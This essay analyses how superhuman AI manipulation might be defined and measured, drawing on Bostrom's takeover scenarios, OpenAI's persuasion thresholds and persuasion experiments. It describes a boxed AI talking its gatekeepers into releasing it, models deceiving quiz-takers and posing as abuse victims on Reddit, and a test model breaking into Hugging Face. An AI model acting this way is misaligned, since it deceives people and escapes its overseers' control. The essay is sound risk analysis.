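# What an AI's social manipulation must surpass to count as superhuman or strategically decisive

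## The claim that manipulation could give an AI decisive power

Arguments about AI takeover describe how an AI system might gain irreversible control over human affairs. Some involve hacking, weapons or economic growth. In others, an AI with superhuman skill at manipulating people could get them to hand over power or to use their own power on its behalf. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that AI would probably reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

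A "superhuman" manipulator could be better than a champion debater, better than a propaganda ministry that runs the television stations, or so good that humanity as a whole could not resist it. An AI that could only beat the debater would be a formidable advocate and useful to a political campaign, but it would not follow that it could dominate the world. That does follow, almost by definition, if humanity could not resist the AI, but the hard part is to show that such an AI is possible. An argument that uses evidence from debating contests to conclude that an AI could manipulate humanity irresistibly therefore relies on two different meanings of "superhuman".

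Writers who agree on most of the evidence can still disagree about whether current AI is superhuman at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, called the leading AI systems superhuman at persuasion "on paper", because they had changed more minds in experiments than champion debaters and professional canvassers had. Three weeks later Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, cited the same experiments but put current systems "well within the human range". Both doubt that the laboratory results have carried over to the real world. They differ because Linch reserves the word "superhuman" for an AI meaningfully better than the very best people, such as Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch considers manipulation at that level a key capability in many of the earliest routes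 to takeover.

### Manipulation as one of six superpowers

The best-known source of the claim is *Superintelligence* (2014), philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might happen if machines exceeded people in general intelligence. Bostrom doubted that any familiar scale could measure such a machine. If a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know from that number what it could do. He instead listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system had a "superpower" if it sufficiently excelled at one of them, by which he meant outdoing the rest of civilisation combined. The tasks are intelligence amplification (an AI's improvement of its own abilities), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

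Bostrom's category of social manipulation covers the skills of modelling people socially and psychologically, manipulating them, and persuading them by rhetoric. He listed three uses for these skills. An AI could recruit human supporters to gain access to resources it lacks. A "boxed" AI, which its developers have cut off from the outside world, could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. An AI could also persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action.

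Persuading a gatekeeper, recruiting followers and influencing a state are very different tasks. A gatekeeper is one person, who may have instructions to refuse whatever the AI asks. A recruiter needs only enough people to say yes, even if millions say no. A state contains ministries, courts and rival factions, so an official whom the AI has persuaded still has to persuade the others. An AI might be excellent at one of these tasks and mediocre at the rest, so evidence of skill at one is not automatically evidence of skill at another.

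Manipulation has a limited role in Bostrom's own takeover scenario. A "seed AI", an early system that can improve itself, becomes better at AI design than its programmers and improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. It then conceals its abilities and prepares. Manipulation first appears at this stage, when the AI may persuade its gatekeepers to give it an Internet connection. It may later persuade human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands". The AI could achieve either goal by hacking instead, breaking out of its confinement or taking over robots and automated laboratories. An AI that had mastered self-improvement could also build the other five superpowers for itself. The scenario therefore lends little support to the idea that manipulation alone would be enough.

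Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom does imagine persuasion alone being enough to take over the world. He asks how costly a takeover would be for a power with a vast technological lead, and imagines one that could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. With a still greater lead, the power could get other nations to disarm voluntarily by persuading "a great majority of their populations" through a brilliantly designed propaganda campaign for global unity. Bostrom treats this as harder than push-button disarmament, and offers it to illustrate what extreme superiority might allow, without suggesting that it is likely.

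The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Bostrom suspected that each superpower would be as hard to build as general machine intelligence, and left open whether an AI could have some of the six for long without acquiring the others. Altman's forecast assumes that persuasion can advance ahead of other abilities. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion will precede the full automation of AI research. If an AI is already superintelligent at everything, manipulation is one of several routes to power, and blocking it would leave the others open. Manipulation therefore needs a separate argument mainly if it becomes superhuman before other abilities do.

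The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* also quote a general objection to the step from ability to power, from computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had reasoned that humans dominate the Earth because their mental faculties are slightly better than those of other animals, so a much more intelligent machine could be immensely powerful. Davis answered that brains had grown far more in the long period before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. If Davis is right, great skill at persuasion could exist for a long time without giving much power to whoever has it.

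### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls the power at stake a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough to permit "complete world domination". An AI that swung a national election, or made its owners the richest people alive, would still fall short of this threshold if other states and companies could stop or outlast the AI.

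Historical examples are hard to agree on. Bostrom says the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one, between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity and a large part of its army in 1941 and 1942. Another reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro as examples, since each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men.

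The Spanish case bears more directly on manipulation because, as another commenter pointed out, large numbers of local rebels joined the few hundred conquerors, in the mistaken belief that they would keep a favoured position afterwards. An AI takeover might likewise look from the outside like a war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. But hostage-taking and epidemic disease also contributed much to the conquest, and nobody can say how far the conquerors would have got by persuasion alone.

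A power with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a tyrant or a machine, but also a democratic world republic or a universal moral code that its followers enforced on each other.

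An AI can have a decisive strategic advantage without forming a singleton, just as the United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into a world government. Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons for restraint, partly because a single unified AI would not have to fear betrayal from within, as human conspirators do. But to maintain a singleton, an AI that relies on manipulation would have to keep its supporters convinced indefinitely, or use their support while it lasted to acquire a more lasting source of power, such as control of weapons or surveillance.

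### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Bostrom's entry does not distinguish manipulation from rhetoric. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) does. It defines persuasion broadly, as influence that shapes what someone believes or does and that the person could in theory resist, unlike coercion, such as a threat of violence. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the quality or independence of their decisions. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, but manipulation does not require falsehood, as when someone plays on a friend's emotions to get a favour.

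El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Writers also use "persuasion" differently. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Linch also includes lies, emotional pressure and true but misleading selections of fact. The broad sense is more useful for questions about power, because an honest argument can get a guard to open a door just as a lie can.

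The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters for evidence because most experiments measure persuasion in general, and often the fairly honest kind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier work studied either persuasion or deception, and that manipulation itself had received less attention. Ethics is one obstacle, because researchers cannot justify really harming participants. For example, a review board is unlikely to approve a study in which an AI befriends a lonely official for three months to get a password.

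A few experiments test manipulation directly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people on financial choices, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements, while a control group read one-sided information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive.

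On the policy questions, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its responses containing such a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. On finance and health, the instructed version did better on some measures. Akbulut and colleagues still call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed position may have been responding to a fair argument in the same conversation.

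Persuasion experiments are therefore indirect evidence about manipulation. They may understate what an AI could do if it were free to lie and had months to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. The policy result is a reason not to assume they understate it by much, at least for short conversations with strangers.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

There is plenty of this indirect evidence. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that more than 80,000 people have taken part in the institute's influence studies alone.

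The studies use much the same method, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is typical. Participants first rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chats about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rate the stance again. The neutral chat is the control, since ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to anyone's arguments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference between them at the end that is larger than chance would produce must come from the conversations.

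Suppose that every group starts with an average rating of 40. After the conversations, the people who talked to the AI persuader average 52 and the control group averages 42. The persuasive effect is

52 − 42 = 10 percentage points.

Suppose people's average attitude score rises from 40 to 52 after they talk to an AI, but would have risen to 42 anyway. The AI's effect is 10 points. If the people who talked to human persuaders average 48, the humans' effect is 6 points and the AI's advantage over them is 4. These numbers are invented, but the gap was similar in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. That estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting attitude and the issue under discussion.

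Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. An average shift of ten points could come from everyone moving ten points, or from one person in ten switching sides, a move of a hundred points, while the others stay put. The average alone does not show which happened, but the second pattern would be much more useful to an AI that needs only one guard in ten to open a door.

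Some studies measure actions as well as opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested fundraising, they recorded how much of a £1 bonus each participant gave to charity, so one percentage point meant one extra penny per person. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome, such as signing a petition, between two groups. Readers have to convert these ratios before comparing them with percentage points.

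The people in these experiments have also agreed to take part, and they read what the persuader writes. Outside the laboratory, a message's effect depends heavily on its reach, the share of the intended audience that receives the message and attends to it. If one person in fifty does so, a ten-point effect on those people averages 0.2 points across the whole audience.

### Four baselines

A claim of superhuman manipulation needs a baseline, meaning the person, organisation or population against which the AI is compared. The narrowest is the best individual persuader, such as a champion debater, veteran fundraiser or gifted politician. The advertising and campaign industries are a bigger rival because they have budgets, data and access to audiences, and can compensate for weak messages by repeating them. State propaganda can add powers that advertisers lack, including censorship and control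 over schools and broadcasters. Humanity's combined resistance is a different kind of baseline, consisting of the indifference, distrust, competing voices and institutions that an AI would have to overcome before people gave up control.

Bostrom's boxed AI may not need to beat any of the four. It has to persuade the people guarding it, and there may be only two or three of them, so its success depends on how well those particular people resist persuasion.

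## How superhuman manipulation has been defined

On page 93 of his book, Bostrom writes that an AI has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at the relevant task, without saying how much is sufficient. On page 104 he adds that the standard is relative to what other agents can do. But he sets different standards for different tasks, and they are easy to confuse.

To have a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity, an AI must "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". For a superpower in strategizing, social manipulation or hacking, its skill must be high compared with "other agents (such as strategic rivals, influence targets, or computer security experts)". The usual summary of a superpower, outdoing everyone else combined, is therefore accurate for only the first three of the six superpowers, which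 do not include social manipulation.

Bostrom's three examples of other agents appear to match the three tasks in order. A strategist has to outdo strategic rivals, a hacker security experts, and a manipulator the people it is trying to influence. On this reading, an AI has the social manipulation superpower if its skill is much greater than its targets' ability to resist. It would not have to be better than the world's best politicians, advertisers and preachers, let alone all of them combined.

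A large gap in general intelligence would not be enough to meet this standard. Bostrom suggests, also on page 93, that a superintelligence might be smart in the way that an ordinary person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. Yet people can trap beetles but cannot persuade them. To measure power, we have to compare the AI's skill at influencing people with their resistance to that influence.

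### Whether two AIs can have the same superpower

Bostrom infers from his definition that no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Whether this follows depends on which standard applies.

Take two AIs, A and B, with capabilities *a* and *b*, and let *h* be the combined capability of everyone else. None of these numbers is negative. Under comparison with combined capability:

If A has the superpower, *a* > *b* + *h*, so *a* > *b*. If B has it too, *b* > *a* + *h*, so *b* > *a*.

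Both lines cannot be true, so at most one AI can have the superpower. Now let *r* be the resistance of the people whom the AIs want to influence. Under comparison with targets:

A has the superpower if *a* > *r*.
B has the superpower if *b* > *r*.

If *a* and *b* are both 10 and *r* is 3, both AIs have it. So if Bostrom's standard for manipulation is what it seems to be, the inference holds for economic productivity but not for social manipulation.

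One could make the inference valid by requiring a manipulator to be better than every other agent, including rival AIs, because two AIs cannot each be better than the other. Bostrom does mention "strategic rivals", but under this requirement an AI that could talk anyone into anything would, oddly, lose its superpower as soon as somebody switched on a second copy, even though people had become no harder to persuade.

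Bostrom partly concedes the point in endnote 29 (p. 279), where he allows that it may sometimes be useful to speak of two AIs as each having the same superpower, in "an extended sense of the word". A superpower would then be relative to a field of action, which could include all of human civilisation but exclude the other AI. This removes *b* from the first line of the algebra and *a* from the second, which resolves the contradiction. Social manipulation does not need this extended sense, because a rival AI was never one of the people being persuaded.

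The mistake matters because Bostrom goes straight from claiming that only one agent can have a superpower to discussing the speed of AI progress and how likely a single project is to get a decisive strategic advantage if progress is fast. An AI that can overcome human resistance may still have a rival that can do the same.

Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, applies the combined standard to all six superpowers. Her version is more consistent than Bostrom's text and makes his inference valid for all six. It also sets a much higher standard for manipulation, and it is unclear what an AI would have to do to meet it.

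Persuasion is harder to add up than economic output. Bostrom remarks in another endnote that a specialised AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still fall short of the rest of the world economy by a factor of about ten thousand. But if one debater moves a listener by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a thousand debaters cannot move the same listener by 6,000. Much of human persuaders' effort also cancels out, as when rival candidates or brands compete. "More persuasive than the rest of civilisation combined" could therefore mean reaching more people, changing more minds in total, or winning when everybody else argues for the other side, and an AI could do one of these without the others.

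### Definitions that compare AI with human persuaders

Most later definitions avoid this problem by comparing an AI with human persuaders one at a time. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an earlier article for Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are the median human, the median professional at their own job (such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating), the peak human, and "genuinely superhuman persuasion". Linch defines the top tier as meaningfully better than the peak human level in several important respects.

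The peak human level combines the skills of different people, and no one person has ever been the best at all of them. Linch's examples are Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton at political discussion in person, Donald Trump at television appearances and tweets, and the top comedians at comedy. Linch does not say at how many of these skills an AI would have to beat the best humans, so an AI that outdid Clinton in person but could not run a television campaign would be hard to classify.

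Placement also depends on how broadly persuasion is defined. Linch includes building relationships, inventing new ideologies and changing what people expect others to do. For example, an AI might convince each general in an army that all the other generals support a coup. If enough of them believe it, the coup gains the support the AI invented. Experiments that use ten-minute chats about tax policy don't measure this skill.

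In October 2026, Linch placed AI persuasion, broadly defined, between the median human and the median professional. In December, Linch gave separate estimates for two settings, placing AI between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, but still between the median human and the professional in the real world. Linch expects most researchers who run persuasion experiments to give more weight to the laboratory results, and so to be more willing to call current systems weakly superhuman. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about whether short conversations are a fair sample of persuasive skill.

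It is also unsettled whether speed counts. In experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first released as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI beat the experts, but coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Someone who judges persuasive skill by the quality of each sentence could call that parity, but there is no reason to slow the AI down when assessing what it can do to people.

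These definitions don't require an AI to be able to persuade everyone. Linch says that superhuman persuasion need not involve "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program. Even a politician as persuasive as Bill Clinton won his two presidential elections with less than half the vote each time. An AI could be much more persuasive than Clinton and still fail with a large share of the people it tried to persuade.

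OpenAI has also compared its models with ordinary people who argue online, using arguments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, OpenAI had its models write similar arguments and paid contractors to rate them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored at about the 78th percentile of the human contributors.

Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling its users. Linch reports that the model's accounts changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of real users. Different accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks the study was arguably unethical but more realistic for that reason, since an AI attempting a takeover would not follow research ethics either.

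If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the 78th percentile is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average and the 98th about 2.1. This large gap cannot all be due to the lying or the live setting, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how persuasive an argument looked, while on the forum the people who held the opinions decided whether they had changed their minds.

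A more basic weakness of percentiles as a test of superhuman ability is that they stop at 100, so an AI that narrowly beats every human contributor gets the same score as one that beats them all overwhelmingly. The contributors are also volunteers on a website, and few are likely to be elite negotiators like Henry Kissinger. A score of 98 or 99 shows that an AI is better than almost everyone who argues on r/ChangeMyView, but not how often it succeeds or how it would do with people who had not invited anyone to change their minds.

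### OpenAI's threshold for convincing almost anyone

OpenAI set itself a more demanding threshold in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which first laid out how it would test its models for catastrophic risks. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously, and included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). OpenAI graded each category on four levels.

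| Level | How persuasive the model's content had to be | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to "a low-quality article" | A weak piece of human writing |
| Medium | Comparable to "typical human-written content", such as a reputable op-ed or a conversation with a random individual | An ordinary human persuader |
| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | A person or organisation that can move a nation |
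| Critical | Enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their "natural interest" | The resistance of the people being persuaded |

From Low to High, OpenAI compared the model with increasingly powerful human persuaders, but at Critical it asked whether almost anyone could resist the model. OpenAI called this level "a superhuman persuasive threat" and "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy". A model could be well above the High level, and more persuasive than every politician and preacher in the country, without coming close to Critical.

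OpenAI said it would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or below. It also admitted that its thresholds were speculative. The definition of the Critical level doesn't specify what fraction of people counts as "almost anyone", how long the model may take, or how badly the action must hurt the person who takes it. For example, someone who buys an overpriced phone contract and a general who betrays their country both act against a natural interest, but the harm to them differs greatly.

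The Critical level would also be hard to test. For ethical reasons, researchers could study only small or simulated harms, and would then have to guess how far the results apply to large, real ones.

OpenAI was also concerned about cost. It observed that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability for almost nothing. It compared a Medium model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". OpenAI was willing to release models at this level, so a released model could do a great deal of persuading.

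In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the category. Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies for the closest tracking only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path to severe harm;
- measurable;
- severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
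- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with older tools;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that the harm is felt at once or cannot be prevented.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they failed, although it mentioned the definition of severe harm in the same sentence. That definition had hardly changed since 2023, when OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and counted persuasion among the dangers.

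The removal is easier to defend for the lower levels than for the Critical one. Human propagandists and fraudsters can already do much of what a Medium model can do, so the risk may not be net new, and a society has some chance to notice and respond to a misleading campaign. But a Critical model could make almost anyone act against their own interests. If OpenAI was right in 2023 that such a model could control nation-states, it could plainly cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. The best reason for leaving out the Critical level would be that nobody knew how to measure it or had shown how a model could reach it.

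Mowshowitz (2025) similarly objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In his view, OpenAI left persuasion out because it had "mundane and reversible" harms in mind, and he did not expect the threat to stay that way. He added that a model with critical powers of persuasion might also be able to convince other AIs. The 2023 levels did not cover this possibility because they concerned people.

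Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI described the change more narrowly in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it would handle persuasion by other means: its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures limit what people do with a model or what the model will do, but none sets a level of persuasive skill at which OpenAI would stop.

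Some kinds of manipulation stayed in the framework under other names. OpenAI listed "research categories", capabilities that it would study but not yet track as closely. One of these, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another, undermining safeguards, includes deception. The framework could therefore still cover an AI that tricked an employee into giving it a password, but as part of a larger plan.

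OpenAI may replace the 2025 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two events prompted the rewrite, both involving hacking. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing, and another, Astra, seemed to be nearing the critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met that level, but still cited the April 2025 framework as its standard.

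### Measuring manipulation by method and by result

Google DeepMind tests its models for harmful manipulation, and included results for Gemini 3 Pro in a report under its safety framework. Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind described the method in March 2026. They separate two things that a definition of manipulation might refer to. "Propensity" is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and "efficacy" is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change.

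The two measures correspond to two kinds of harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it tries to get round a person's ability to reason. It also has a harmful outcome if it works and the change is bad for the person. They compare this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Under a law of that kind, a clumsy manipulator that ruins one vulnerable person is a greater concern than a skilled one that harms no one.

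In the nine experiments, how often an AI used manipulative tactics (propensity) did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people (efficacy). An AI that rarely appeals to guilt or fear could persuade more people than one that does so in every message. A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of whether an AI is superhuman at manipulation. This count may still help a company decide whether to release a model, because the company can count the tactics before the public has talked to the model.

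To measure efficacy, the researchers had participants exchange at least five messages with the model. The participants then reported their beliefs again and completed two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for money. The control group only read information cards, so the experiments measured how much a conversation with the model adds to slanted reading material. They did not compare the model with a human persuader or test it against a fixed level of resistance. Because even an unskilled human persuader might have more influence than the cards, the experiments can show that a model influences people, but not that it does so better than a person would.

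Akbulut and colleagues also argue against replacing human participants with AIs that play users, as some researchers do, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind and so depends on both parties. Their results support this, since the model's influence differed significantly between the United States, Britain and India, and between policy, finance and health. If resistance varies this much among volunteers discussing everyday subjects, no single number can represent "human resistance" in a comparison with targets.

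### Four test cases

Four imaginary AIs show how much the definitions differ. Suppose a persuader asks strangers to break a serious rule at work. An average person succeeds with 1 stranger in 100, and the best person alive succeeds with 2 in 100. All numbers in these cases are invented.

| AI | Better than human persuaders? | Overcomes targets' resistance? | Exceeds everyone else combined? | OpenAI's 2023 level |
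|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than every human, but rarely succeeds | Yes, slightly | No | No | High at most |
| Convinces almost anyone, one conversation at a time | Yes | Yes | No | Critical |
| A million copies of an average persuader | No, copy by copy | No | No | Medium |
| Two equally skilled rivals, each able to convince almost anyone | Both, compared with people | Both, if unopposed | Neither | Critical |

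Knowing that an AI is more persuasive than every human tells us little about how well people can resist it when even the best human persuaders usually fail. If the best human persuades 2 strangers in 100, an AI that persuades 3 is better than every human but still fails with 97. Linch might not call this AI "superhuman" because its lead is too small to be meaningful. Doubling its success rate to 6 in 100 would remove that objection, but 94 people would still be unmoved.

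The AI that convinces almost anyone succeeds with 95 strangers in 100, but can hold only one conversation at a time. If each takes half an hour and the AI never stops, it talks to 48 people a day, or about 17,500 a year. Talking to all eight billion people alive would take it more than 450,000 years, so how dangerous it is depends on whom it talks to. The AI meets OpenAI's Critical threshold and fits Bostrom's description of an agent whose skill is high compared with its targets'. It has no superpower on Grace's combined standard, at least if measured by the number of minds changed, because people change far more of one another's minds every day.

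Each of the million copies is no better than an ordinary person and persuades 1 stranger in 100. But together they can hold 48 million half-hour conversations a day. If enough people agreed to talk, the copies would persuade 480,000 people a day, about 10,000 times as many as the single AI that convinces almost anyone. Yet they fit OpenAI's Medium level, which covers cheap, moderately skilled persuaders and which the company was prepared to release. Linch's definition of persuasion includes mass persuasion, so the million copies might rank in a higher tier as a group than any of them would alone.

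Bostrom recognised that numbers could provide some superpowers and not others. On page 93 he imagines a collection of human-like minds large enough to have the economic productivity superpower but without the strategizing one. Numbers may not be enough for persuasion either. A million average persuaders can find every person in a country who is ready to agree, but if the one official who matters is among the 99 in 100 who refuse, sending more copies may not help.

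The two rivals want opposite things, and each is as persuasive as the AI that succeeds with 95 strangers in 100. Each passes a comparison with its targets when tested alone. Neither exceeds everyone else combined, since everyone else includes the other, although both might do so in the extended sense of Bostrom's endnote. OpenAI's Critical level does not mention opponents, so both would meet it in a laboratory. But if one AI urges a guard to open a door and the other urges the guard to keep it shut, at most one can get its way. If both could reach the same guards, they could not both succeed 95 times in 100, even though the guards had become no better at resisting either AI.

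## Comparison with the best individual persuaders

Until recently, most experiments compared AI with ordinary people and found them about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, converting each result into standard deviations because the studies used different rating scales. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no difference.

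The studies' results varied much more than chance would explain. The studies also used models that are now old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, format and topic together, AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. They warned that with only twelve comparisons this pattern might be noise, but later experiments support it.

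One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had already found that an AI was more persuasive than humans in conversation. The researchers suspected that human persuaders in earlier experiments had little reason to try hard, so they paid theirs for success. Each persuader chatted with someone taking a ten-question quiz, who earned money for correct answers, and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

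Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when it was misleading people. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Others got 62.4% right on questions where a human tried to mislead them and 55.1% right on questions where Claude did.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, apparently because people noticed its deception. After a quiz taker had seen through one of its false arguments, Claude's success rate with that person fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders were about as successful after being caught as before. Lying may therefore reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than a human's when it has to deal with the same person repeatedly.

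In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the same human persuaders. These persuaders had an incentive to try, but they were online workers who had not been selected for their skill.

### Experts against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with demonstrably skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments were about British policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

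The researchers recruited ordinary people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 others and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted to choose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively.

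Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Notice and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
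|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice; 8 hours' paid research; 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice; 16 hours' paid preparation, including coaching; 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |
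| AI | – | – | Written instructions | About 13.9 |

Every group except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters earned a further bonus for each conversation. This bonus averaged £8 to £10 and rose with their persuasive effect relative to the AI's.

The AI average of 13.9 comes from the first two experiments. Including the canvasser experiment lowers it to about 12.9, so the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points rather than 5.6. Its lead over the coached debaters is 4.1 points. The researchers directly estimated that coaching added 1.0 point, a difference small enough to be chance.

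A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, because someone with only twenty or so conversations can score highly through luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so the researchers would have expected from chance alone.

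Scores barely differed among humans in the same group. The researchers put the typical spread between individuals at about 0.7 points, so a coached debater who equalled the AI would be about six standard deviations above the group's average. That makes the AI's lead look enormous, but if champions and semifinalists get nearly the same score, the test, a short typed chat with a stranger, may give exceptional persuaders little room to show their skill.

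The results also give some evidence on whether people changed sides, which an average shift doesn't show. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some may have moved only from just below the midpoint of the scale to just above it, but the AI clearly did more than strengthen existing support. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed.

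### Why the AI was ahead

The AI wrote far more than the humans, and almost instantly. Its average message was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a coached debater's was 59 words and took 110 seconds. Multiplying message length by the average number of exchanges gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation from the AI and 280 from the debater.

To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran a version of the AI whose messages were about as long and as slow as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

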